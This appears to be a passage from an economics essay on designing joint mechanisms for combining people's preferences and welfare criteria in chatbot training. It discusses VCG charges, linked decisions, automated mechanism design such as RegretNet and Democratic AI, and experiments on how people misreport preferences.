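With a fee of 2, A would vote for maximin even if it believed in the sum, unless it valued the sum at more than 1 point. With a fee of 5, A would have to value the sum at more than 4 points to vote for it. A fee of exactly 1 cancels A's material interest in the vote, so A votes for whichever rule it believes in, as long as it cares at all.

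The right fee differs between groups. B gains 3 points from the sum and pays no VCG charge, so its fee should be 3. C loses 4 points, so the developer should pay C 4 for a deciding vote for the sum. To set fees that make votes sincere, the developer needs to know everyone's utilities. A joint mechanism could calculate the fees from people's reports, but that would give people a new reason to misreport. If A says X is worth 9 to it instead of 10, the developer still trains X and still charges A 4, but the fee for A's vote falls from 1 to 0.

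A uniform fee, fixed in advance from data about similar groups, avoids this problem. But a careful two-stage designer could also choose such a fee for stage one by working out stage two first. Some of the benefit that the post attributes to a joint mechanism may therefore come from planning both stages together, which doesn't require one.

### Linking several decisions

Linking can also bring gains when no money changes hands. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) begins with two people choosing between options a and b. Each person values b over a by −2, −1, 1 or 2 points, with equal probability, and they want to choose the option with the higher total value. If one of them prefers b by 2 and the other prefers a by 1, they should choose b. But if they ask each other how much they care, both will always answer 2. With a single decision, the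 best rule that gives neither of them a reason to lie is to vote and toss a coin if they disagree.

Now suppose they face two such decisions. The first person prefers b by 2 points on the first decision and by 1 on the second, while the second person prefers a by 1 point on the first and by 2 on the second. Both votes tie, and the coin flips might give each person only the decision they care less about, though both would rather swap. To prevent this, each person must mark exactly one decision as important. If they disagree on a decision, the person who marked it as important wins. If both or neither did, a coin decides.

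People now have a reason to be honest, since marking the wrong decision wastes their influence. Someone who cares equally about both decisions marks one at random, so mistakes still happen. The relevant cases are decisions on which the two people want different options and one of them cares more. With separate votes, the coin gives the wrong result half the time. Jackson and Sonnenschein, in a longer version of the paper from 2004, work out how often it happens with linked votes:

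- If both people care unequally about their two decisions, both mark honestly and there is no mistake.
- If one of them cares equally about both, that person's random mark leads to a tie half the time, and the coin is wrong in half of those ties, so the chance of a mistake is ¼.
- If both care equally about their own two decisions, both marks are random and the chance is ½.

The middle case can happen in two ways, because either person can be the indifferent one. The average is therefore $(0 + ¼ + ¼ + ½)/4 = ¼$, so linking just two decisions halves the number of mistakes.

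With $K$ decisions, each person gets a budget of reports that matches how often they are expected to have each preference. In this example, they must report each of the four values on a quarter of the decisions. Their real preferences may not fit this budget exactly, so they may have to lie on some decisions. The share of lies falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so four times as many decisions mean about half the share of lies. The proof covers any finite set of options and possible preferences, under certain conditions. It also shows that all equilibria give people close to the intended average utility when $K$ is large.

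The gains can come quickly. In another example, two people compete for an object that each of them values at 1 or 10, with equal probability. Under the best honest mechanism without payments, the expected total value per object is:

| Number of linked decisions | Expected total value per object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.19 |
| 4 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 7.69 |
| no limit | 7.75 |

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a detail of the proof. The original paper claimed that people would lie on as few decisions as the budget allowed. Suppose someone wants caution, caution and brevity in three decisions but has to ask for caution, brevity and humour once each. They can lie only once by asking for humour in the second decision. But if humour would be terrible there, they may prefer to ask for brevity in the second and humour in the third,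 which takes two lies. The theorem still holds because the share of lies shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows.

A developer could use linking for a chatbot by asking participants to rank disputed topics such as medical advice, political summaries and dark humour by importance. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that rankings are enough in their voting example even if the designer doesn't know how strongly people feel in general, provided that preferences for the two options are symmetric. Participants have to accept or refuse the whole package, because if they could withdraw from single decisions, they would assign their unwanted reports to those decisions and then withdraw. With three or more people, the mechanism also has to check whether some of them are coordinating their reports, and replace suspicious reports with random ones.

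The theorem requires each person's preferences to vary from one decision to the next, because someone whose preferences are identical on every topic has nothing to trade. It also applies only to rules that are Pareto efficient on average, before people know their preferences. Applying maximin to each decision separately fails this condition. If the three groups in the running example swapped positions at random from one decision to the next, all of them would do better on average under the sum. Linking can therefore replace charges under the sum criterion, but it doesn't provide a way to apply maximin to every decision while keeping people's reports truthful.

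More importantly for the 2015 proposal, the theorem is about linking copies of the same kind of decision. Voting on a welfare criterion and reporting preferences about a chatbot are different kinds of decision, and there is usually only one vote on the criterion. Jackson and Sonnenschein write that little is known in general about linking a few dissimilar problems. The theorem doesn't prove the post's claim that a combined mechanism generally does better, though the claim is plausible.

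### Bundling

Jackson and Sonnenschein mention a more familiar kind of linking, in which a monopolist sells several products as a bundle. Suppose a customer values each of two products at £1 or £2, independently and with equal probability. If the seller offers them separately, it earns an average of £1 per customer on each product at either price, because only half of customers will pay £2, so it earns £2 on both. If it sells only the pair, for £3, three-quarters of customers buy and it earns an average of £2.25 per customer. A customer's total value for the bundle tends to be proportionally closer to the average than their value for a single product, so the seller can set a price that suits more people.

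Whether bundling is better also depends on whose gains are counted. If the seller charged £1 for each product, every customer would buy both, for an average total value of £3. The bundle shuts out customers who value each product at £1, which reduces the total to £2.50. On average, the seller, who designed the mechanism, gains 25p and the customers lose 75p. Likewise, a developer that says its joint mechanism is optimal may be judging it by the developer's own goals.

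### When views depend on other people's preferences

So far, each participant has known how much each result is worth to them, but this becomes doubtful once they care about fairness. A believes in maximin and dislikes X because it leaves C with only 1 point. If C would actually get 6 points from X, the worst-off group would get more under X than the 5 points it gets under Y, so maximin would select X. A therefore can't say how much it wants X without knowing how much X is worth to C.

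Economists call such values interdependent, and they cause problems for the mechanisms discussed so far. The VCG proof assumed that C's report doesn't change how much the others value each policy. Now it does, since C can influence A's opinion of X by complaining about it. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that their linking mechanism still has an approximately truthful equilibrium when values are interdependent, but that in some settings there may be other equilibria in which people are far from truthful.

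*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies people who have both private preferences and private information about a fact that affects everyone. It proves that when this private information has more than one dimension, no mechanism that relies only on reports can generally reach the efficient result, even under favourable conditions. This adds to earlier impossibility results for interdependent values.

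A small example shows why. A hospital, A, knows the risk $r$ of a medical topic. A second party, B, wants the chatbot's level of caution, $x$, to equal $r$, while A wants it to equal $r + a$, where $a$ is A's private taste for extra caution. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between $x$ and the level it wants, so their total loss is lowest halfway between the two levels, at $x = r + a/2$.

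| Risk $r$ | A's taste $a$ | Caution A wants | Best caution for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

In the top two rows, A wants the same thing, but the developer should choose different levels of caution. A will cooperate in both cases only if it is indifferent between the two levels. It loses 1 point at a caution of 1 and nothing at 2, so the developer must charge it exactly 1 point more for a caution of 2. In the bottom two rows, A wants a caution of 1, so the developer must charge it exactly 1 point less for a caution of 2. No charge can meet both requirements, because the right level depends on why A wants caution and A's choices reveal only how much of it A wants.

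Bergemann and colleagues get around this by using data that arrive after the decision. Suppose the developer can measure $r$ once people have used the chatbot. It then charges A for B's loss, $(x - r)^2$, calculated from the measured risk instead of from A's report. After the charge, A is left with

$$-(x - r - a)^2 - (x - r)^2$$

which is highest at $x = r + a/2$, the best level for both together. A now wants the developer to choose that level, so it reports both the risk and its taste honestly. The idea is the same as in the VCG mechanism, but A can no longer reduce its charge by misstating the facts.

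They prove that honesty is exactly optimal if the later data fully reveal the fact, or if the data give an unbiased estimate and utilities depend on it linearly, because the errors then cancel on average. If the estimate only becomes accurate as data accumulate, the mechanism approaches the efficient result, and they bound how quickly it does so. For language models, they suggest users' engagement could provide the data, but engagement might be a poor measure of medical risk because people can enjoy bad advice.

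This could help with disagreements about facts that look like disagreements about values. Two people may support different safety rules because they expect different amounts of harm, and the developer can eventually measure the harm. But no later data will show whether maximin is the right criterion. Bergemann and colleagues also say that their positive results fail if people's payoffs depend on other people's preferences, as they do for anyone who believes in maximin.

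They also compare their approach with a mechanism by the economist Claudio Mezzetti, which collects reports in two stages. People first report their information, the designer makes the decision, and people then report how satisfied they actually are. The second reports determine the charges. This mechanism can handle satisfaction that depends on others, but a person's second report affects only what other people pay, so that person has no reason either to lie or to answer carefully.

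### Asking before people know their interests

The revelation principle compares designs in which people know the same things when they report. A two-stage design could have an advantage if it asked about the criterion before people knew which one favoured them, as in the veil-of-ignorance experiments. Suppose each participant believes in maximin and values its use at 2 points. As calculated earlier, someone who could end up in any of the three positions expects to gain only 1.33 points from the sum, so without charges they vote sincerely for maximin. If participants vote after learning their positions, those in A's and B's positions will choose the sum, which gives them 5 and 3 points more.

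Asking people before they learn their interests replaces several incentive constraints with one. Honesty then has to be worthwhile only on average, rather than in every position, so a gain from lying in one position can be offset by a loss from lying in another. A mechanism that asks everything after people learn their interests may therefore do worse than a two-stage design that asks about the criterion early, even if it makes better use of the answers.

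This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a joint mechanism can also collect information at two different times. It could collect views on the criterion this year and preferences next year, and base the policy and the charges on both. The proof of the revelation principle still works if the joint mechanism collects each piece of information when people would have had it in the original procedure.

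Secrecy between the stages can help for a similar reason. If participants report their preferences without knowing which criterion won, a lie benefits them only if it helps on average across the criteria that might have won. This can deter lies that would help under one criterion and hurt under another. It doesn't deter A in the running example, because claiming that Y is worth 0 gets A what it wants under maximin and changes neither the policy nor A's charge under the sum.

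An early agreement also has to hold after people learn their positions. Suppose the alternative to the project is an existing model worth 3 points to each group. Under the sum with VCG charges, A, B and C end up with 6, 8 and 1 points. Someone who doesn't yet know their position expects 5 points, so they agree to take part. Once C learns its position, it prefers the existing model. The developer can rely on the early agreement only if C can't withdraw, but users of a public chatbot can always stop using it.

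## What would a joint mechanism for AI training look like?

The joint mechanism below is a made-up illustration, but it is complete enough to show where the difficulties lie.

### A mechanism for three groups

In the running example, X gives groups A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 1, Y gives each of them 5, and Z gives them 0, 4 and 9. Each group $i$ makes a report in three parts:

1. It reports its utility for each policy, $u_i$. The developer could also estimate these utilities from comparisons, if some of the comparisons include money.
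2. It names the criterion it believes in, $p_i$, which here is either 1 (the sum) or $-\infty$ (maximin).
3. It states how many points of utility it would give up to have the developer use that criterion, $s_i$.

For each criterion $p$, the developer finds the policy $\pi_p$ that it selects from the reported utilities, and then adopts the criterion with the highest total satisfaction:

$$S(p) = \sum_i \Big[u_i(\pi_p) + s_i\,\mathbb{1}(p_i = p)\Big]$$

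The term $\mathbb{1}(p_i = p)$ is 1 if group $i$ named criterion $p$ and 0 if it didn't. Suppose again that A and C believe in maximin, B believes in the sum, and $s$ is 5 for each. Maximin then scores 25 and the sum 24, so the developer adopts maximin and trains Y.

The developer then sets VCG charges, counting satisfaction instead of utility.

| Group | Others' satisfaction without it | Others' satisfaction with it | Charge | Group's satisfaction after the charge |
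|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 23 | 15 | 8 | 2 |

A can manipulate this mechanism, although it looks sensible. If A claims that Y is worth 0 to it, maximin selects X, and maximin's score rises to 29. The developer announces maximin, trains X and charges A 4. A ends up with 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 instead of 7, provided that it still gets satisfaction from the use of maximin when that use depends on its own lie.

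VCG charges fail here because the proof that they make honest reporting optimal requires a list of options that no report can change, and A's report changes which policy "maximin" stands for. The developer could restore truthfulness by treating each pairing of a criterion with a policy as a separate option. But the pairing with the highest total satisfaction would be maximin with X, at 29. Everyone would report honestly, but the developer would announce maximin without having followed it.

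The developer could replace money with a budget of, say, 30 points a year for each group, and deduct the charges from it. Points would then be valuable only for influencing later decisions, so a group with points left in December and nothing more to contest would have no reason to avoid the charges.

### Counting the incentive constraints

With $\theta_i$ again standing for group $i$'s private information, a strategyproof mechanism has to satisfy

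$$U_i(\theta_i;\, \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge U_i(\theta_i;\, \theta_i', \theta_{-i})$$

for every group, every truth $\theta_i$, every lie $\theta_i'$ and every set of reports from the others. $U_i$ is the group's satisfaction after charges. Its first entry is the truth about the group, and the entries after the semicolon are the reports.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of policies and groups. Suppose each group rates each of three policies low, medium or high, names one of two criteria, and says whether that criterion matters a little or a lot. Each group then has 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible reports. Three groups can have 108³, or about 1.26 million, combinations of true reports, and in each combination each group could tell 107 different lies. The mechanism therefore has to satisfy about 404 million constraints. Adding a fourth policy would raise the number to about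 33 billion, and adding a fourth group instead would raise it to about 58 billion.

A two-stage design for the original case needs about 7 million constraints. About 3 million make the groups report their ratings honestly under each of the two criteria, and the rest make them vote sincerely. A developer could reduce the joint mechanism's constraints much further, to 34,668, by requiring only that honesty be best on average over the other groups' likely reports, but would then have to know which reports were likely.

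### Searching for a rule by computer

A computer can search for rules that satisfy hundreds of millions of constraints, far too many to check by hand. This is called automated mechanism design. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed it in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* for combining conflicting preferences when participants can't pay. They proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes tractable if the mechanism may use chance, because the probabilities can vary smoothly and the computer can solve a linear programme instead of trying combinations of all-or-nothing choices. By the designer's standard, the resulting mechanism is at least as good as the best deterministic one.

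Even a linear programme becomes slow when there are many possible reports. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) describes an auction with two bidders, three items and five possible values for each item. Its linear programme has about 4 million constraints, counted as above, and took 69 hours to solve.

Their alternative, RegretNet, uses neural networks to turn bids into an allocation and payments. Training relaxes the incentive constraints and penalises the network for regret, the most that a participant could gain by lying. In the notation used above, the average regret of participant $i$ is

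$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{\theta_i'} U_i(\theta_i;\, \theta_i', \theta_{-i}) - U_i(\theta_i;\, \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\Big]$$

In the example with three groups, A's regret is 4, because its best lie raises its satisfaction from 7 to 11.

Each round of training starts with a sample of participants' true values. For each participant, the computer searches for the most profitable lie by adjusting a guess step by step. It then changes the network to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable. In the small auction, training took just over nine hours and left less regret than the linear programme, presumably because the linear programme only considered five values per item. The method also closely matched nearly all the optimal auctions for several items that economists had worked out mathematically.

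A developer could apply the same method to the mechanism for A, B and C. The network would take in utilities, criteria and their importance, and produce a policy and charges. Some measure of how good the outcome is would replace revenue, and somebody would still have to choose that measure beforehand.

### What low regret leaves open

If the average regret is exactly zero and every set of values could turn up in the sample, the mechanism is strategyproof. Dütting and colleagues also prove that, with enough samples, regret on new cases will be close to regret on the training cases. But these results concern the true regret, which is the gain from the most profitable possible lie, and a computer search may miss that lie.

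*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder search for profitable lies in several published auction networks. The researchers first looked for the best lie about each item separately, then used these lies as starting points for the full search. The figures below are for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

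| Network | Regret by the original test | Regret by the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's original test used 1,000 random starting points, and its result held up under the improved test. RegretFormer's original test used only one, and the improved test found about 71 times as much regret. ALGnet's original regret figure had to be wrong because it was lower than 0.0022, the gain from lying about a single item. You et al. conclude that RegretFormer's high revenue probably comes from breaking the incentive constraints.

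An accurate average can also hide large gains from lying for a few groups. If one group in a thousand could gain 5 points by lying and the others could gain nothing, the average regret would be 0.005. The groups with the most to gain are the most likely to look for a lie that works.

Regret measures only what someone can gain by lying alone. VCG charges under the sum criterion have zero regret, but A and B can still gain by colluding. With honest reports, the developer trains X and A pays 4. If B claims that X is worth 12 to it instead of 8, A pays nothing and B still pays nothing. A could then share the saving with B.

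The population may also change after training. An and Du warn that learned mechanisms can lose their incentive properties when participants differ from those in the training data. If the designer keeps updating the rule from people's reports, participants may also misreport now to get a better rule later. Chatbot developers would face this problem because they retrain their models regularly.

Another approach is to search only among rules guaranteed to be truthful. In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022), a computer learns the bidders' weights, a bonus for each outcome and the outcomes themselves, which may be lotteries. The auction then maximises the weighted total and charges bidders as VCG does, so there is no regret to measure. A developer could use pilot data to set the weights and handicaps discussed earlier, but these rules can only maximise weighted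 sums. A joint mechanism that has to satisfy supporters of maximin needs a wider search, which brings back the problem of hidden lies.

### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a neural network to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. This rule is probably the closest thing to a joint mechanism that anyone has built.

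In their game, four players each received coins in every round. One player got 10, and the others each got the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule divided the fund between them. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and three familiar rules divide it as follows:

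| Rule | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to train networks that imitated human players. These simulated players voted for whichever rule tended to pay them more relative to the coins they started with. Another network then learned a rule that maximised their votes.

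Real players tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final game for more money. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely. (This is random dictatorship with two options.)

| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
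| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |

The paper reports 2,508 participants in the first three contests, although the votes add up to 3,260. In another experiment, 61 people trained for about an hour to divide the fund and earned £2 for each vote they won. The 244 players who compared them with the learned rule gave the rule 62.4% of their votes.

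The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on selfish players paid mostly the poor players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poor players whose support the rule was meant to win. A developer who designs a mechanism for perfectly rational participants might make the same mistake.

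Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider this less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority, but C has no such protection in the running example. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. They also don't know whether people would have voted differently if someone had explained the rules to them, or if they had known that an AI designed one of the rules. They describe the method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, which is not support for government by AI.

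The learned rule did worst where inequality was greatest. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports that it won 43.5% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when the poor players had 2 coins each. In the preprint's survey of players after they voted, the best predictor of someone's vote was which rule they thought would benefit them individually, though their views on fairness mattered too.

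The study therefore shows that a computer can find a more popular rule than those people had designed, but it is less informative about joint mechanisms. Nobody stated a welfare criterion. The researchers chose to maximize votes, and each vote mixed self-interest with ideas of fairness. The learned rule also used only players' contributions, so there were no reported preferences to lie about.

### Lotteries and long menus

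Research on selling several goods suggests that the best joint mechanism may be complicated. Like a seller, the designer of a joint mechanism faces people who each have several pieces of private information, and has a goal other than maximizing their total utility.

Suppose a company sells access to two specialised models, one for legal questions and one for medical questions. It has three equally common kinds of customer:

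| Customer | Value of the legal model | Value of the medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Small law firm | £1 | £0 |
| Clinic | £0 | £2 |
| Insurer | £3 | £3 |

Without lotteries, the company can do no better than charge £2 for the medical model and £5 for both. Law firms buy nothing, and the company earns an average of £7/3, or about £2.33, per customer. It could sell law firms the legal model for £1, but insurers could then buy that model alone for £2 less than it is worth to them. To sell insurers both models, the company would have to lower the price of the pair to £4, so it would gain nothing overall.

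The company can do better with a lottery that offers a 50% chance of access to the legal model for 50p. A law firm values this chance at 50p, so it loses nothing by buying. An insurer values it at £1.50, so buying it would leave the insurer £1 better off. But the insurer is already £1 better off if it buys both models for £5, so it has no reason to switch. The average revenue rises to £2.50.

The menu now has three options, one for each kind of customer. With ten models, the company could offer 1,023 bundles even without lotteries. An and Du note that the best mechanisms for selling several items can need delicate randomisation and menus that grow exponentially.

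The parallel has limits, since a company that only wanted to maximise its customers' total value could use VCG and would not need a clever menu. But that simple case does not cover a developer who wants to respect participants' views about maximin as well as their preferences. Each group in the example reports five numbers, so the optimum may well be complicated.

### What this means for language models

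A developer can easily implement a lottery by using one trained model for some of a chatbot's conversations and another for the rest. In the running example, the developer wouldn't need to train Y, because an even mixture of X and Z is at least as good for everyone. Mixing five trained models in steps of 10% gives 1,001 possible policies.

Policies that aren't mixtures of existing models require much more computation. RegretNet's test starts with 1,000 lies and improves each one 2,000 times, or 2 million steps for one participant in one case. A developer can't train a language model at each step, so the search would have to use a fixed set of trained models, much as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments, and estimate from people's reports how much they would like each mixture.

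An and Du describe another way to avoid training runs, the token auction, which was proposed in 2024. Several advertisers' language models write one text together, and each advertiser's bid determines how much its model influences the next word. The auction can use payments like those in a second-price auction if the way bids affect the text satisfies a condition called monotonicity. But each advertiser reports only a single number, and nobody reports a welfare criterion.

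*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests using automated mechanism design for AI alignment, but mostly for a different problem, which is finding rules under which self-interested AI systems serve people's goals. The open problems listed in An and Du's 2026 review still include reliable incentive guarantees for flexible networks and the joint design of incentives, data collection and aggregation for AI training.

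### How much a simple rule can secure

A simple mechanism may come close enough to the best one that searching for the best one is unnecessary. Suppose a company sells one model and doesn't know what customers will pay. It could ask one randomly chosen customer what the model is worth to them and offer it to everyone else at that price. The customer who names the price can't buy, so they have no reason to lie.

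Write $R(q)$ for the average revenue per customer at the price that a share $q$ of customers would pay, and $R^*$ for its highest value. A random customer's price makes every $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the expected revenue is the area under the curve $R(q)$. If the curve never bends upwards, it lies above a triangle with base 1 and height $R^*$, and so

$$\int_0^1 R(q)\,dq \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} R^*$$

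The company is therefore guaranteed at least half the highest possible expected revenue. If values are spread evenly between £0 and £1, it gets two-thirds.

Similar results exist for several goods. If a customer's values for the goods are independent, a seller can earn at least a fixed share of the maximum possible revenue by either pricing each good separately or selling everything as one bundle, whichever earns more. Independence is doubtful for a chatbot, since someone who wants cautious medical answers may well want cautious legal ones.

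For a shared policy without charges, random dictatorship's guarantee of $1/k$ of the best total extends to every criterion. If no utility is negative, each of the $k$ groups can expect at least $1/k$ of what it would get from any other policy $\pi^*$. Dividing everyone's utility by $k$ also divides any power mean by $k$. Writing $\bar{u}$ for the groups' expected utilities under the lottery, it follows that

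$$M_p(\bar{u}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\, M_p\big(u(\pi^*)\big) \quad \text{for every } p$$

The developer gets this guarantee without asking anyone about a criterion, though participants who care which criterion the developer uses may not like that.

In the running example, the lottery does much better than its guarantee, and a perfect joint mechanism could add at most 2 points to the total or 1.33 points to the lowest utility. With many participants who all have different favourites, a more elaborate mechanism could improve on the lottery by far more.

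## Do people report better when each step is easy to understand?

The theoretical advantage of a joint mechanism depends on participants finding the report that serves them best. Many people would struggle to find it, and some would get worse results by trying. Two stages that are each easy to understand might avoid the problem, as *mechanism design and voting* suggested.

The post offers no evidence on this, but economists have found in experiments on auctions and school admissions that people usually report more honestly when they face one easy choice at a time. Those experiments split a single choice into steps, whereas a two-stage design separates views about fairness from preferences, so the benefit may not carry over.

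### When honesty is obviously best

Strategyproof rules can still confuse people. Honest bidding is the best strategy in a sealed-bid second-price auction, yet bidders in laboratories regularly bid too much. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. Write $s$ for the honest strategy and $s'$ for any other. At the first point where the two differ, compare every result that each could still lead to, whatever the other participants do and however chance falls. Honesty is obviously best if

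$$\min u_i(s) \;\ge\; \max u_i(s')$$

A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, for every participant, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to you. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If you quit at $7, you get nothing. If you stay in and plan to quit at $10, the worst outcome is also getting nothing, so you should obviously stay. In the sealed-bid version, a bid of $11 might win the item for $2, while an honest bid of $10 might lose. To see that $11 is no better, you have to go through the rivals' possible bids case by case and notice that $10 would also have won whenever the price was below $10. Li proves that a strategy passes his test exactly when someone who can't reason case by case could still recognise it as best.

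Whether a rule passes the test can depend on the order of events. In the running example, X gives groups A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 1, Y gives each of them 5, and Z gives them 0, 4 and 9. Suppose the developer uses random dictatorship and everyone names a favourite before the draw. A might honestly name X and get 0 because the developer draws C, or name Y and get 10 because the developer draws B, so the rule fails. If the developer instead draws a group first and asks only that group, A chooses between 10, 5 and 0 when drawn. Each group has the same chance of being drawn as before, and honesty is now obviously best, although two of the three groups are never asked.

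Many useful rules can't pass this test in any form. Li shows this for top trading cycles, a method for swapping items among three or more owners. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) adds that rules for stable matching, such as those that assign doctors to hospitals, generally fail too.

Even a majority vote between the sum and maximin fails Li's test, because A might vote for the sum and still get maximin, or vote for maximin and still get the sum, depending on how B and C vote. Yet few people would find a vote between two options confusing. Li's test therefore doesn't capture everything that makes a question easy, and a simple stage-one ballot would fail it.

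### Step-by-step formats in the laboratory

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups bid for money prizes in sealed-bid auctions and others in ascending auctions. The groups also divided four smaller prizes in order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists or by taking turns to pick. Another 404 people divided prizes once, for stakes twelve times as high. The instructions never mentioned that honesty was the best strategy.

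| Measure of mistakes | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize divisions that honest play would not have produced | 36% | 7% |
| The same, played once for higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

The errors in the sealed-bid auctions were large compared with the profit of about $4 that an honest winner could expect. The errors in the prize division are even more striking, because people only had to list amounts of money from largest to smallest, yet 29% of the lists they submitted contained a mistake.

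These results don't show which feature of the step-by-step format helped. In *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated Li's two auctions and added formats in between. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched the price rise until the auction was decided. In another, they bid live as the price rose but couldn't see when their rivals dropped out. Watching the price rise accounted for about 50% of the reduction in mistakes, and seeing rivals drop out for almost 40%. Bidding live, the only one of these changes that makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, accounted for 12%, which was not statistically significant.

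The live formats did help in the first auction, which may matter for AI training, where people might vote on a criterion only once. But Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect this was because people were more familiar with live auctions. In an unfamiliar variant, live bidding gave no advantage even at first, though participants had already played ten ordinary auctions.

Another explanation for the prize results is that taking turns draws attention to the right comparison. Someone whose turn it is compares the best remaining prize with the second best. Someone writing a list has no particular reason to consider what swapping two neighbouring entries would do, and the most common mistake in Li's experiment was to swap the top two. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) develops this explanation and points out that the prize experiment can't separate it from Li's explanation,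 because taking turns provides both benefits. The paper also reports a 2024 study by Bó and Hakimov, in which people played honestly 98% of the time when they took turns but 77% of the time in a version of top trading cycles. Both formats were obviously strategyproof, so passing Li's test doesn't guarantee honest reports.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's result weakens the case for two stages. If much of the benefit comes from letting people watch the outcome develop, a joint mechanism with a good display might also provide it.

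### Misreporting in real admissions

People may make mistakes in laboratories because little is at stake, so admissions to training programmes provide a better test. Many programmes use deferred acceptance, in which applicants submit a ranked list and a computer applies to their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the others, whose applications move to the next programme on their lists. This continues until there are no more rejections. Because every acceptance is provisional, applicants lose nothing by ranking first a programme that is unlikely to accept them, and honest ranking is the best strategy.

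*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) studied 1,714 American medical students who had just used such a system to apply for hospital posts. The students entered a simulated match with five programmes, each worth a gift card of a different value. They only had to rank the programmes by value, but 23.3% did not. About two-thirds of these students listed all five in the wrong order, and most of the rest left some out. Each student also had a randomly assigned test score that affected the programmes' choices. Misreporting fell from 28.6% among students in the second-lowest tenth of scores to 14.0% in the second-highest.

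In Israel, graduate programmes in psychology let applicants rank funded and unfunded places at the same university separately. Funding came with no conditions, so hardly anyone had good reason to prefer the unfunded place. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place where a funded one was also available. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. The organisers had repeatedly told applicants that honesty was best. This method detects only one kind of misreport, but surveys described in the published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, indicate that other kinds are common too.

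Applicants also tend to leave out programmes that they think will reject them. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites evidence of this from Chilean university admissions, even among applicants with room left on their lists. Limiting the length of the list makes the problem worse, because a long shot then takes the place of a safer choice. A developer who asked people to name only their top three policies out of twenty would create the same incentive.

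People may also misreport for reasons other than confusion. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) explores whether applicants protect themselves from disappointment by leaving out schools they are unlikely to get into. Such applicants may understand the rules, so simpler steps might not change their reports. Fear of disappointment seems less likely to distort a vote on a welfare criterion, because losing that vote isn't a judgment on the voter.

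Splitting the application into steps does help. *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (Lanari Bo and Hakimov, 2020) compared ordinary ranked lists with a format in which students applied to one school at a time. More students behaved truthfully in the step-by-step format, and more of the matches were stable, meaning that no student and school would both have preferred each other to the matches they got. The researchers attribute the improvement to the feedback students received after each application.

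### Descriptions that make honesty easy to see

A developer could also keep a one-shot format and describe it better. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) recommends describing a mechanism to one participant at a time, as a menu of options that the other participants have already fixed. For deferred acceptance, this means telling applicants that the others' lists determine which programmes are open to them, and that they will get whichever of those they ranked highest. Applicants can then easily see that an honest ranking is best, whereas the usual description, which explains every round of applications, requires a mathematical proof to show this.

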